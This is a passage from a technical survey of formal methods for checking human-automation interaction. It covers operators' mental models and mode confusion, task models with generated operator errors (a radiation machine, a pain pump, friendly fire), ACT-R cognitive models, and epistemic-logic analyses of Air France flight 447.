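The first is that the operator knows exactly which commands are available. Bolton and colleagues describe a telephone that would violate it. The user can normally put one caller on hold to speak to another, but can't put an emergency number on hold. Someone who has called for help and wants to relay the advice to a person waiting on the other line will find that the usual hold command is missing. Rushby's final autopilot would violate it too, if ignoring a button counts as not offering the command. The capture button stops working once levelling-off begins, but the pilot's model doesn't distinguish between before and after.

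The second condition requires the operator's mental model to allow for every event the machine can produce, though the model may also allow for events that never occur.

Neither condition covers modes, so Combéfis and Pecheur add a separate property. A mental model is *mode-preserving* if the operator's belief about the machine's current mode is always correct. A model checker can decide both properties by running the mental model and the machine model together and searching for a pair of states that violates either property.

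### A robot with one mode too many

To illustrate these definitions, suppose a warehouse robot has one button, which switches it on and off. The robot automatically pauses when someone stands in its path and restarts when they leave. If the operator presses the button during a pause, the robot switches off. It therefore has three modes: moving, paused and off.

Nobody has told the operator about pausing. In the operator's mental model there are only two modes, and a robot that halts by itself has switched off. The models disagree after one event:

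| Event | Robot's mode | Mode in the mental model | What the robot may do by itself next | What the operator thinks it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Moving | Moving | Halt | Halt |
| The robot halts because someone is in its path | Paused | Off | Restart | Nothing |

The button is available in both modes, so the first condition of full control holds. The second fails because the robot can restart, but in the mental model it can't. The mental model isn't mode-preserving either. An operator who believes the model may start clearing a jam at the back of the robot, and the robot will restart when the person in front walks away.

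The operator does not need to learn the third mode, because what matters for safety is whether the robot can move without a command. The analyst can therefore group moving and paused together as "live" and keep "off" separate. While the robot is live, it may halt or restart at any time, and pressing the button switches it off. While it is off, nothing happens until someone presses the button. This mental model has two modes, like the mistaken one, but it allows full control and always gives the correct mode.

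The choice of modes is essential because, if the analyst required only full control, a mental model with a single state would pass. In that model, the button always works and the robot may halt or restart at any time. An operator who knew only this would satisfy both conditions without ever knowing whether the robot was switched off.

The two-mode model also assumes that the operator has seen everything that has happened. Even a perfectly trained operator who arrives after the robot has stopped can't tell whether it is live or off. A lamp that stays lit while the robot is live would show which, provided the operator looks at it.

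### Can anyone know what an operator believes?

The main objection to all of these methods is that mental models are hard to obtain. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman, who observed that people's models of machines are incomplete, unstable, hard to "run" in the head and without firm boundaries. A finite state machine has none of these defects. Researchers have tried to extract mental models with questionnaires, but the extracted model may not describe what the same person believes a month later or under stress.

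Rushby's answer is that the analyst needs only a plausible mental model, perhaps based on the training material, rather than any particular person's. That is probably good enough for a designer looking for faults. Rushby also suggests comparing an operator's manual with the machine it describes, or checking a mental model that suits one airliner against another airliner to find what pilots switching between them need to learn.

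Proving that a design is safe requires a stronger answer. One option is to compute what operators need to believe instead of asking what they do believe. Heymann and Degani proposed an algorithm for this. The analyst first groups the machine's states into classes that the operator must be able to tell apart, and the algorithm then merges states within each class wherever this creates no inconsistency.

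The method of Combéfis and Pecheur does not require the analyst's classes. It first groups all states that offer the same commands. It then splits a group if the same command leads from two of its states to different groups, or if an observation that is possible in both states does. When no further split is needed, each group becomes one state of the smallest mental model that allows full control. If the model must also preserve modes, the method keeps states with different modes in separate groups. In the robot example, moving and paused stay in one group because the button switches the robot off from either state, and no observation is possible in both.

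Combéfis and Pecheur tried this on an air conditioner, which they modelled from its user manual. The machine had 154 states, and the smallest mental model had 27. The user could ignore the fan speed but had to know the temperature setting, because the "up" and "down" buttons weren't available at every setting. If the buttons were always available and did nothing at the limits, the user could ignore the setting too and would have much less to remember.

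*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) applies the method to a partial model of a Boeing 777 autopilot, taken from ADEPT, a NASA tool for designing prototypes of automation. The algorithm reduced one part of the model from 7,680 states to 25. For the part that controls airspeed, it couldn't construct an adequate mental model and returned a trace that showed a potential mode confusion. The full autopilot model was too large to analyse, so these results don't rule out confusion that arises between its parts. *Learning system abstractions for human operators* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues) compares this algorithm with one that learns the mental model from examples of the machine's behaviour, and reports that neither was clearly better. *Automatic Detection of Potential Automation Surprises for ADEPT Models*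 (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2016) describes how to run this kind of analysis within ADEPT.

The algorithm's failures to find an adequate mental model are more convincing than its successes. If the machine model is accurate and no mental model allows full control, then no operator can always know which commands are available, however skilled or well trained. This conclusion requires no assumptions about psychology. If the algorithm does find an adequate mental model, the result is a specification for a training course, and somebody still has to show that the training works.

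An operator who starts with an adequate mental model of the automation may not keep it. The researcher Denis Javaux started with a model of everything an operator needs to know and let the rarely used parts fade, following a theory of how people learn from experience. For one autopilot, the faded model led to mode confusion in rare conditions, which are often when the pilot most needs to understand the automation. Because this result comes from a theory of learning, it shows how confusion could develop but not how often it does. The smallest mental model is also not necessarily the easiest to remember. Twenty-five states is a lot for one part of an autopilot, and merging states to make the model smaller may produce categories that make little sense to a pilot.

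Full control also doesn't account for lapses in attention. The 2014 study explicitly excludes operators who get distracted and miss an observation. An analyst can relabel the observation as an internal action and rerun the check to see whether the operator would still have full control without ever noticing that event. This is a harsh test, but it would identify the signals that safe operation depends on.

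*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) instead describes learning a finite-state model of the operator from a cognitive architecture, a program that simulates human perception, memory and choice. The researchers use this model to compute a strategy for sharing control between person and machine. They then simulate the parts together and use any counterexamples to correct both the human model and the strategy. This avoids asking operators what they believe, but the simulations can only make the human model match the cognitive architecture more closely, and the architecture may itself simulate people inaccurately.

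## What happens when the operator follows or departs from the procedure?

An operator who understands the automation perfectly can still skip a step or press the wrong key. To predict the consequences, analysts need a description of the operator's goals and how the operator tries to achieve them. Human factors engineers already write such descriptions, called task models, when they design procedures, displays and training. Much of the work on formally checking task models uses the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), a language that Matthew Bolton and colleagues designed for the purpose.

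### From a procedure to a model

*A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) describes a task as a hierarchy of activities and single actions, such as pressing a key. An activity can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. The table shows part of a task from *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models* (Bolton and Bass). In this task, a practitioner programs a pump that lets patients give themselves pain medication. One of the values to enter is the minimum delay between doses.

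| Activity | Starts if | Repeats while | Finishes when | Consists of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the delay | The display asks for the delay | – | The display moves on | Change the delay, then accept it |
| Change the delay | The value differs from the prescription | The value still differs | The value matches | One or more of: change a digit, move the cursor, clear |
| Accept the delay | – | – | – | Press Enter |

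The last column must also show how the parts fit together, and EOFM has nine operators for this. The choice among them affects how many sequences of actions are allowed. Three actions in a fixed order allow one sequence. If the human operator must do all three but in any order, there are six, and if the human operator may also leave out any or all of them, there are 16.

At any moment, each activity or action is ready, executing or done. A ready activity starts executing when its place in the hierarchy allows it, its starting condition is true and its finishing condition is false. If the finishing condition is already true, the activity goes straight to done, so a practitioner who finds the right delay already on the display presses Enter without changing it.

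A program translates the task model into the language of a model checker. The analyst writes separate models of the device, its interface, the environment and the operator's mission (the goal for that run) by hand. In an example by Bolton and colleagues, a driver with cruise control approaches a traffic light. The driver acts, and then the other models update. The light may change, another car may merge from a ramp, and the driver's car moves one interval closer to the light. The model checker checks whether the driver can ever run a red light.

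If such a property holds, the team is safe as long as the operator does only what the task model allows. This is useful to know because a procedure could easily be unsafe even when the operator follows it.

### Procedures that are unsafe to follow

Before landing, a pilot has to set the ignition so that the engine can restart, lower the landing gear, arm the spoilers and extend the flaps. Spoilers are plates on the wings that reduce lift, and they may deploy too early if the pilot arms them before the landing gear doors have fully opened. *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods* (Bolton, 2010) models this task with the steps in a fixed order and then in any order. When the order was free, the search found a violation of a safety property even though the pilot had made no error.

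An analyst finds such a problem only by thinking to ask about it. Bolton, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying Human-Automation Interaction with Specification Properties Generated from Task Analytic Models*, therefore generate some of the questions automatically from the task model:

- Can every activity and action start, and can it finish?
- Does everything that starts eventually stop executing?
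- Is there a point after which the operator can never perform any task again?

The first question, whether an activity can ever start, can't be checked directly because the model checker accepts only statements about all possible runs. The translator therefore generates the claim that the activity never starts, G ¬(activity = executing), for the model checker to test. A counterexample is the desired result, because it is a run in which the activity starts. These checks can find a step that the machine prevents the operator from reaching, or a task that the operator can begin but not complete. They don't show that completing the task is safe.

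### How to generate errors

In early studies, analysts inserted errors into task models by hand where they expected trouble, so the studies couldn't reveal the effects of errors that nobody expected. In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) insert errors throughout the task model, using a classification by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel.

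Hollnagel classified errors by what an observer would see, leaving aside their causes. Four of the nine basic types concern timing, such as starting an action too late, and the 2012 method leaves them out because its models have no clock. The other five are omitting an action, jumping ahead to a later one, going back to an earlier one, repeating one, and doing something that isn't in the plan (an intrusion). More complicated errors are combinations of these. Swapping two neighbouring actions, for example, counts as two errors because the operator skips one and then comes back to it, so an analysis that allows only one error doesn't cover swaps.

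The translator replaces each action in the task model with a structure that lets the operator perform the action correctly, omit it, repeat it, or perform any other available action before it, after it or in its place. A counter records the errors, and once it reaches the analyst's limit, the operator makes no more.

Without a limit on departures from the procedure, the operator could do almost anything and there would be little point in having a task model. The limit also keeps the number of cases down. Suppose a procedure has ten actions and the operator may skip any of them. There is one way to skip none, ten ways to skip one and 45 ways to skip two. The last column of the table also includes cases where the operator replaces an action with one of the other nine.

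| Errors allowed | Patterns with omissions only | Patterns with omissions and replacements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| At most one | 11 | 101 |
| At most two | 56 | 4,601 |
| At most four | 386 | 2,224,601 |
| No limit | 1,024 | About 26 billion |

A model checker doesn't have to check these patterns one at a time, because many of them lead to the same state. But Bolton and colleagues found that the number of states still grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed. When the task had only two actions, but the operator had 16 to choose from and could make up to eight errors, the search used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

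### A radiation machine that changes power too slowly

The main case in the 2012 study is a radiation therapy machine that loosely resembles the Therac-25. It has an electron mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode for deeper tissue. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times the beam current, and a device called a spreader has to be in place to weaken and spread the beam. The operator uses five keys: X or E to choose the mode, Enter to confirm, Up to go back and B to fire. The requirement is that the beam never fire at X-ray power with the spreader out of place:

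G ¬(beam fires ∧ X-ray power ∧ spreader out of place)

For an operator who follows the procedure, the search covered 1,648 states in 0.9 seconds and the property held. With one error allowed, it found this counterexample in 44 seconds:

1. The operator intends to give electron treatment but presses X. The machine sets the beam to X-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
2. The operator notices that the display shows X-ray data, presses Up to go back, and presses E.
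3. The spreader moves out of the way immediately, but the power takes time to change.
4. The operator confirms the treatment, the machine indicates that the beam is ready, and the operator presses B.
5. The beam fires at X-ray power with no spreader in place.

The operator's only error is the first key press. The operator then does what a careful operator should, including noticing and correcting the mistake. When Bolton and colleagues excluded that error, the original machine was safe with any other single error.

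They changed the design so that the machine shows the beam as ready only once the power is correct. With one error allowed, the property now held across 114,708 states, and the search took 47 seconds. It also held with two, three and four errors. The new design might well be safe for any number of errors, because the protection no longer depends on the operator. Checking it against an unrestricted operator would settle this, and should be feasible with only five keys.

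The fault closely resembles one that the real Therac-25 had, which is some evidence that the method finds faults that matter. But the researchers knew about the accidents when they built the model, and the search could find the fault only because the model included the delay in changing power. The spreader moves instantly in the model, and if the power had also changed instantly, the original machine would have passed this test.

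### A pain pump that accepts the wrong delay

Bolton and Bass generate errors differently, based on the psychologist James Reason's account of slips. A slip happens when someone knows how to do a task but does it wrong because their attention lapses. In the model, the operator can misjudge the conditions on an activity and so skip the whole activity, repeat it, or start it at the wrong time.

This also keeps the model smaller. In the earlier method, every extra error adds activities to the structure around each action, and each activity adds a variable with three possible values. In this method, a slip is only an extra transition between states of the existing task model, and the only new variable is the counter. With at most *k* slips, the counter has *k* + 1 possible values, so it can multiply the number of states by at most *k* + 1. In benchmarks with up to 16 slips, the number of states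 grew linearly.

The case study is the pain pump from the table above. The practitioner enters a dose, a delay and an hourly limit, and the pump must never start treatment with a value that differs from the prescription. Bolton and Bass tested the original pump and two repairs. One repair changes the pump so that it won't start until the practitioner has reviewed the prescription. The other changes only the procedure, which now requires a review. That may be all a hospital can do with a pump it has already bought.

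| Version | Slips allowed | Requirement | States visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | Holds | 4,072,083 | 2 min 46 s |
| Original | 1 | Fails | 1,591,373 | 1 min 10 s |
| Pump enforces review | 1 | Holds | 43,033,617 | 23 min 41 s |
| Procedure requires review | 1 | Holds | 44,532,648 | 30 min 14 s |
| Pump enforces review | 2 | Fails | 98,736,453 | 32 min 19 s |
| Procedure requires review | 2 | Fails | 3,655,441 | 1 min 48 s |

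In the original pump's failure, the practitioner sets the dose, forgets to change the delay, accepts the wrong value on the display and carries on as normal.

Both failures with two slips began when the practitioner mistook the delay screen for the screen that starts treatment. Bolton and Bass thought this unlikely, so they removed that slip and ran the searches again. Both repairs still failed, in more believable ways. In each case, the practitioner first forgot to change the delay. With the pump that enforces a review, the practitioner then overlooked the delay again during the review, and with the new procedure, started treatment instead of reviewing. Bolton and Bass saw no obvious way to prevent these failures.

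Excluding the unlikely slip did not change the result here, because the requirement failed anyway. If the requirement had held, the proof would have depended on the judgement that nobody confuses those two screens.

With the pump that enforces a review, the two slips could easily have a single cause, like the two missed alarms in the earlier example. A practitioner who wrongly believes that the delay is already correct will leave it unchanged both times. The proof that the pump is safe with one slip doesn't cover this practitioner, because the one mistaken belief causes two slips.

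Early models of the pump were too large for the model checker, so Bolton's thesis moves from a representative model of a commercial pump, the Baxter Ipump, to a reduced version and finally to a simpler pump. In the version that Bolton and Bass used, each value is just "correct" or "incorrect", and pressing Up on an incorrect value may or may not make it correct. That is enough to determine whether treatment can start with a wrong prescription, but it treats a delay that is one minute too long the same as a tenfold overdose. The model also assumes that the practitioner is always trying to enter the right prescription, so the analysis doesn't cover misreading it.

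### Errors defined by the task

The radiation and pump methods each missed the fault that the other found. One reason is that the radiation method changes single actions. A practitioner who omits one press of Up on the pump can still correct the value, because the activity repeats while the value is wrong. The pump fault appears only if the practitioner skips the whole activity.

Bolton, Molinaro and Houser combine the two approaches in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*. They define an error as any violation of the rules by which activities and actions move between ready, executing and done. The error is an omission if an activity or action wrongly moves to done, an intrusion if it wrongly starts, a restart if it wrongly begins again, and a delay if it stays in its current state when it should move on. The operator can also enter the wrong value,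 enter the right value in the wrong place, or misremember something.

With one error allowed, this method found both of the earlier faults and confirmed both repairs. Checking the repaired radiation machine took 2.7 seconds, while checking the repaired pump took about three hours and 1.2 billion states, even though the pump model was heavily simplified. The method can therefore require a lot of computation, although in benchmarks the number of states again grew only linearly with the number of errors.

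A model checker also returns only one counterexample per search, and repeating the search returns the same one. A third case involved an Apache helicopter pilot who must not fire on friendly targets. To find more than one counterexample, Bolton and colleagues ran 56 searches that allowed errors at different points in the task, which took 34 hours in total. The procedure was safe if the pilot followed it, but errors at 39 points could lead to friendly fire.

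That number is less alarming than it sounds. In 23 of the 39 cases, the pilot did something else when he or she should have asked for clearance to fire. In two others, the pilot fired by mistake, which no change to the displays would rule out. In six more informative cases, the pilot remembered the wrong location and got clearance for that one. These cases match real incidents in which Apache crews fired on their own side, and the researchers regard the match as evidence that their method is valid. The evidence is fairly weak, because their description of the task came from the same public report as the incidents. They had no helicopter on which to test the other failures.

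### What a limit on errors leaves out

At best, these methods prove that the team is safe if the operator makes at most *k* errors of the listed kinds, and the list is incomplete. The slips method, for instance, doesn't cover operators who do the steps of a fixed sequence in the wrong order, drift into an unrelated task that begins the same way, or intend the wrong action because they misunderstand the task.

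An operator's error can put the machine in a state for which the task model has no next step. A real operator would try something else, start again or give up, but the modelled operator does nothing. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that the model checker then stops exploring that sequence of events. A property can therefore hold partly because the modelled operator stopped acting before any harm could occur. Analysts could guard against this by repeating the automatic check for points after which no task is possible, with errors included, and examining every such point it finds.

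The methods also treat all errors as equally possible, so they don't predict how often an operator will press X instead of E, and they don't explain why it happens. *Validation of a Formal Method for Human Error Rate Prediction* (Son, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) predicts error rates by combining EOFM with statistical model checking and an established method for estimating human reliability.

### When people misunderstand each other

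The tasks so far have had one operator. EOFM can also describe several operators, each with their own tasks, who can share information, as when two people hear the same alarm. An extension adds communication between operators. Analysts can use it to generate miscommunications much as they generate other errors, by letting a message arrive with the wrong content.

In an invented example of such a check, an air traffic controller tells a pilot to fly a heading of 090. The pilot repeats the heading back, and the controller corrects any mistake. The requirement is that the pilot never turns to a heading the controller didn't intend.

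| Messages that go wrong | Pilot hears | Controller hears in reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 090 | 090 | The pilot flies 090 |
| The instruction | 190 | 190 | The controller corrects the pilot |
| The reply | 090 | 190 | The controller repeats the instruction |
| Both | 190 | 090 | The pilot flies 190 |

The procedure is safe with one miscommunication but not two, and only if the controller compares the reply with the instruction. If the controller forgets to, a single misheard message is enough to make the procedure unsafe, so an analysis that considers only miscommunications would overstate its safety.

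Bolton's *Novel Developments in Formal Methods for Human Factors Engineering* cites a 2016 paper with Pan on properties for assessing how well a collaborative procedure performs when people both misunderstand each other and make mistakes. Bolton and colleagues expect their newer classification of errors to work for teams too, because a misheard heading is much like a wrongly entered value, but they left testing this to future work.

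In the last row of the table, two messages have to go wrong in ways that cancel out. This is more likely than it looks, because a controller who has just said "090" expects to hear "090" back and may hear it whatever the pilot says.

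## Can a proof take account of what the operator thinks and knows?

A task model can include a controller who mishears a pilot's reply, but only if an analyst adds the error, and nothing in the model connects the error with what the controller expected to hear. To make that connection, analysts must model the operator's mind as well as the operator's actions.

Researchers have tried two approaches. One uses cognitive models, which imitate how people perceive, remember and choose. The other uses logics of knowledge and belief to work out what a person could conclude from the information available, without modelling those processes.

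### How ACT-R produces an action

The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R, one of the best-known cognitive architectures. It has separate modules for vision, memory, the current goal and hand movements, and each module shares its results through a buffer that holds one item at a time. To model a particular task, the modeller writes production rules, such as "if the goal is to check the altitude and memory has supplied the cleared altitude, look at the altimeter". The program then repeats a short cycle:

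1. Find every rule whose conditions match the buffers.
2. Choose the rule with the highest utility, a number for how useful the rule is, after adding some random noise.
3. Carry out that rule, which takes about 50 milliseconds and may change a buffer or start a movement.

Only one rule runs at a time, so reactions take time. In the altitude-capture case, the display changed only a tenth of a second before the captain adjusted the climb rate. A pilot modeled in ACT-R would need one rule to look at the display, about 85 milliseconds to shift attention to it, and another rule to react. These steps take 185 milliseconds before the hand can respond, so the modeled pilot would still make the adjustment.

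Memory in ACT-R also takes account of time. Each remembered fact has an activation *A*, which rises when the person uses the fact and then decays. In the simplest version, if *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the seconds since each use, then

*A* = ln(*t*₁^−0.5 + *t*₂^−0.5 + …)

The person recalls the fact if its activation *A*, plus noise, exceeds a threshold τ. With noise of size *s*, the chance of recall is 1/(1 + e^((τ − *A*)/*s*)). The table applies this formula to a pilot who has read a cleared altitude, with τ = −2.5 and *s* = 0.4 chosen for illustration.

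| When the pilot read the altitude | Activation | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds ago | −2.30 | 62% |
| 400 seconds ago | −3.00 | 22% |
| 400 seconds ago and again 100 seconds ago | −1.90 | 82% |

In this model, the pilot forgets the altitude because time has passed without a reminder, not because the modeller specified that the pilot may omit a step. A design that repeats the altitude makes forgetting less likely.

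### Errors that nobody inserted

Most formal work on cognition has used much simpler models than ACT-R. A programmable user model describes what the user wants and knows, and assumes the user does whatever seems to serve the goal. Wang and Pinto report that Butterworth, Blandford and Duke analysed such models with theorem proving, and that Rukšėnas, Curzon and colleagues used model checking.

A cash machine shows how an error can emerge. The user wants cash, and the requirement is that nobody leaves without their card:

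AG (user leaves → user has the card)

One cash machine pays out and then returns the card, while another returns the card first and pays out only when the user has taken it.

| What the user does | Cash first | Card first |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the whole procedure | Holds | Holds |
| Leaves on reaching the goal | Fails | Holds |
| Follows the procedure but may walk away at any step | Fails | Fails |

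In the second row, the counterexample for the cash-first machine is a user who takes the money and leaves without the card. The analyst never listed this as an error; it follows from the assumption that people stop when they have what they came for. The third row, where the analyst does insert errors, gives the same verdict for both machines. The cognitive model is more useful to a designer because it shows why the card-first machine is better: a user who still wants the cash has a reason to stay.

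Rukšėnas and colleagues later extended their model to cover cognitive load and salience, which is how strongly a cue stands out. This matters because a prompt that works for a user with nothing else to do may fail for a busy one.

Cerone, Lindsay and Connelly applied model checking to the Operator Choice Model, which is specific to air traffic control. In this model, a controller scans the display, decides which aircraft are in conflict, decides what to deal with first and acts. The controller can therefore miss a conflict in more than one way, for example by not looking at the pair of aircraft or by looking and misjudging them. The researchers wrote the known patterns of failure as temporal logic properties and checked whether these covered everything the modelled controller could do. Model checking revealed a pattern that they did not cover and that the analysis of the experimental data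 had overlooked. This is a good use of a cognitive model because psychologists can then look for the new pattern in the data.

Simulations have produced emergent errors too. Wang and Pinto describe two models of pilots who take a wrong turn while taxiing. In one, built in the D-OMAR architecture, several intentions compete unconsciously and the wrong one wins. In the other, built in ACT-R, the error comes from interactions between the pilot, the copilot, the controller and the layout of the airport. These explanations suggest different remedies, and reproducing the wrong turn in a simulation doesn't show which is right.

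### What a mind costs in states

A cognitive model needs variables for what the operator remembers and wants, as well as for the machine's state. Suppose an analyst added memory and goals to the pain pump model described earlier. The practitioner might remember each of four values correctly, wrongly or not at all, and might be pursuing any of five goals, which makes 3⁴ × 5 = 405 mental states. The original pump model had about 4.1 million states, so the combined model could have up to 1.6 billion. Many of those states would never occur, but the search has to establish that. Wang and Pinto likewise conclude that cognitive models are harder to verify than task models because they are more complex.

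ACT-R adds a further difficulty because activation is a real number that changes all the time. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* describes a project that considered ACT-R and Soar, which engineers also use to program the machine. The project developed ways to translate a cognitive architecture's rules into Uppaal, a model checker for state machines with clocks. Uppaal suits the 50-millisecond cycle because each rule can become a transition that takes a fixed time.

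Memory is harder to translate. An analyst could let every attempt at recall either succeed or fail. A proof would then cover every lapse the ACT-R model could produce, but the analysis would treat a fact read a second ago like one read an hour ago, and capturing that difference was a major reason to use ACT-R. Alternatively, the analyst could ignore the random noise in memory activation and assume that the most active memory is always the one retrieved. This keeps the search small but excludes the errors that noise causes.

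Wang and Pinto cite a similar translation by Neogi, who started from a Soar model of people and automation handling air traffic contingencies. Neogi turned the model into an automaton with both discrete and continuous behaviour, and used the automaton to verify safety properties as the automation took on more of the work.

### Does a good architecture make a good model?

Psychologists have tested ACT-R's general mechanisms in many experiments, but only part of this evidence carries over to a particular model built in ACT-R. The experiments support the claim that memories fade and simple decisions take time roughly as ACT-R predicts. They can't show that airline pilots have a rule for checking the altimeter. The modeller supplies the rules and the initial knowledge, and ACT-R can run a model of a pilot who always checks the altimeter or of one who never does.

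The result also depends on the model's parameter values. In the memory example, lowering the threshold from −2.5 to −3 raises the chance of recall after 400 seconds from 22% to 50%. Laboratory experiments on memory don't establish which threshold suits a tired pilot on a night flight, so someone would have to fit it to data from similar pilots doing similar work.

A proof about an ACT-R operator therefore depends on the architecture, the rules and numbers that the modeller added, and the translation into the model checker. The general experiments support only the architecture. Wang and Pinto add that models in general-purpose architectures take considerable effort to build and tend to be brittle, and they consider such models unsuitable for systematic verification.

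The cash machine model assumes only that people sometimes leave once they have what they want, which is easy to test by watching people use cash machines. A crude model with one well-supported assumption may be more useful in a safety argument than a detailed model with thirty untested rules.

### What could the pilot know?

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, starts from what the operator can observe. Two states of the system look the same to a pilot if every instrument the pilot can see has the same reading in both. The pilot *knows* a statement if it is true in every reachable state that looks the same as the actual one. Writing K for "the pilot knows", an analyst can require that a stall never go unrecognised:

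AG (stall → K stall)

The requirement fails if the displays look the same in some reachable stall as in normal flight. Rushby's analyst had to write down what the pilot believed, but here the model checker computes what the pilot knows from the displays. Unlike knowledge, belief (written B) can be false.

Wang and Pinto found very little work that applies this logic to human operators and few tools that support it. They describe two analyses of a real accident, both of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

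According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode without the usual protection against stalling. Inappropriate control inputs then destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of the speed readings with the procedure for it, did not recognise the approach to the stall, and never diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings became inconsistent.

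### A stall that looks like normal flight

The first analysis is by Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta (2014), in *Model checking degrees of belief in a system of agents*. Wang and Pinto write that it reproduced a conclusion of the US National Transportation Safety Board, that just before the crash the pilots believed none of the signals on the cockpit display. Their account is wrong about the investigation, which the BEA led with the American board's assistance. It also doesn't match the extended version of the analysis by Chen, Primiero and colleagues (2015), *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic*, which examines how strongly the pilot would believe that the aircraft was stalling.

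The model records the aircraft's actual temperature, speed, vertical speed, altitude, attitude and thrust, using a few coarse values for each. The pilot sees a reading for each of these except thrust, and a reading may be wrong if its sensor has failed. The stall warning works correctly but switches off below 60 knots, even if the aircraft is stalling. Chen and colleagues started from normal cruise, let sensors fail, and found about 160,000 reachable states.

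They measured the strength of a belief by counting. If 20 states look the same to the pilot and the aircraft is stalling in one of them, the pilot believes in a stall to degree 1/20, or 5%. They then asked whether the aircraft could be stalling while the pilot's belief in a stall was below 5%:

EF (stall ∧ B<5% stall)

The check found 25 states where this could happen, and took less than eight seconds. In five of them, the belief was below 1.5%. In those five states, the probes were frozen, the nose was up, and the speed was so low that the warning was silent. Lowering the nose, which is the right response, would raise the speed and restart the warning, so the pilot would seem to have caused the stall by trying to escape it. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a visual indicator for this situation to let the pilot rule out some of the other states.

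This account of how a warning system can mislead is convincing, but its percentages are much less meaningful. Counting treats all states that look alike as equally likely, so the result depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Splitting each of the 19 harmless states in the example into two lowers the belief from 5% to 1/39, or 2.6%, although nothing about the pilot or the aircraft has changed.

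Chen and colleagues also define a version that weights each state by the chance of reaching it, but this requires a number β that sets how much weight the agent gives to later steps. If a machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each step and looks the same when broken, the agent believes with probability 0.1β/(1 − 0.9β) that the machine has broken. This probability is 9% if β is 0.5 and 91% if β is 0.99. They used counting for the flight because they assumed the pilots did not know how often each component fails.

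The modelled pilot also has no memory of earlier readings. The real crew had heard the stall warning before it fell silent, so they had evidence that the modelled pilot lacks. Chen and colleagues say that they did not aim to represent the accident accurately, and their model starts at 38,000 feet, while the real aircraft was cruising at 35,000. They show that frozen probes and a silent warning together could hide a stall, but they do not establish what the crew of flight 447 believed.

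### What an unsafe action reveals

The second analysis goes in the opposite direction, from what the pilot did to what the pilot didn't know. Wang and Pinto describe a version by Ahrenbach and Goodloe called Agent Safety Logic. In *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, Ahrenbach (2018) extends it to actions that change the situation and checks the argument in the proof assistant Coq.

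Let *p* be the conditions under which a hard nose-up command would be safe. Ahrenbach takes these to be that the aircraft is in normal law and that all the speed readings show cruising speed. The argument has five steps:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| *p* is false | The aircraft was in alternate law and the readings disagreed |
| B *p* | Pilots act only if they believe the action is safe |
| ¬K *p* | Nobody can know something false |
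| B K *p* | People who believe something also believe that they know it |
| ¬K ¬K *p* | Otherwise the pilot would also believe ¬K *p*, which contradicts the previous step |

So the pilot didn't know that the command was safe, and didn't know that he didn't know. Wang and Pinto report this conclusion correctly.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, but a startled pilot might pull back on the stick without believing anything about safety, and another might knowingly take a risk to avoid a worse one. The step also implies that the pilot believed every part of *p*, including that all the speed readings showed cruising speed. But the BEA describes a different failure, in which the crew did not connect the loss of the readings with the right procedure. Ahrenbach writes that a mistaken belief in normal law is the only explanation for the nose-up commands, but the BEA lists the commands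 in its summary of the accident without giving that explanation.

Ahrenbach also proves that the same conclusion follows whenever a pilot does something unsafe, and derives it for Copa Airlines flight 201 and Asiana Airlines flight 214 as well. These accidents are therefore not evidence for the logic, because the same conclusion would follow for any accident that began with an unsafe command.

The practical proposal is a monitor that checks whether the conditions for each command's safety hold. If they don't, the monitor infers what the pilot has missed and dims the less important displays until the pilot corrects the command. This could help a pilot who has misread the situation. But if the pilot understands the situation and has chosen the lesser danger, the inference would be false and the monitor would hide information because of it. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly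 Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) restates the axioms of Agent Safety Logic in another proof assistant, PVS, which gives more confidence in the derivation but not in the assumption about pilots.

### Pilots who draw every conclusion

Both analyses use a logic in which people are perfect reasoners. One of its standard principles is

(K φ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → K ψ

Under one rule of the logic, anyone who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. Another rule makes everyone know every theorem of the logic. Together they imply that people know all the logical consequences of what they know, a problem called logical omniscience. Suppose a pilot knows that the altimeter shows a rapid descent while the nose is up and the engines are at high thrust, and knows that this combination means a stall. In the logic, the pilot knows at once that the aircraft is stalling. A real pilot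 with alarms sounding may never draw that conclusion. Ahrenbach's assumptions about knowledge are weaker than those of most such logics, but they include both rules.

The negative results are therefore more convincing, as they are in the search for an adequate mental model. If even a perfect reasoner can't tell from the displays that the aircraft is stalling, no pilot can. But a real pilot might not combine the information in time, even when the displays would always let a perfect reasoner detect the stall.

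Wang and Pinto list several proposed repairs. One adds "impossible worlds", in which the laws of logic may fail, so that a person can consider possible a situation that careful thought would rule out. Another, "algorithmic knowledge", treats a person as knowing only what some stated procedure can work out. Others replace classical logic with a weaker one or let people forget things.

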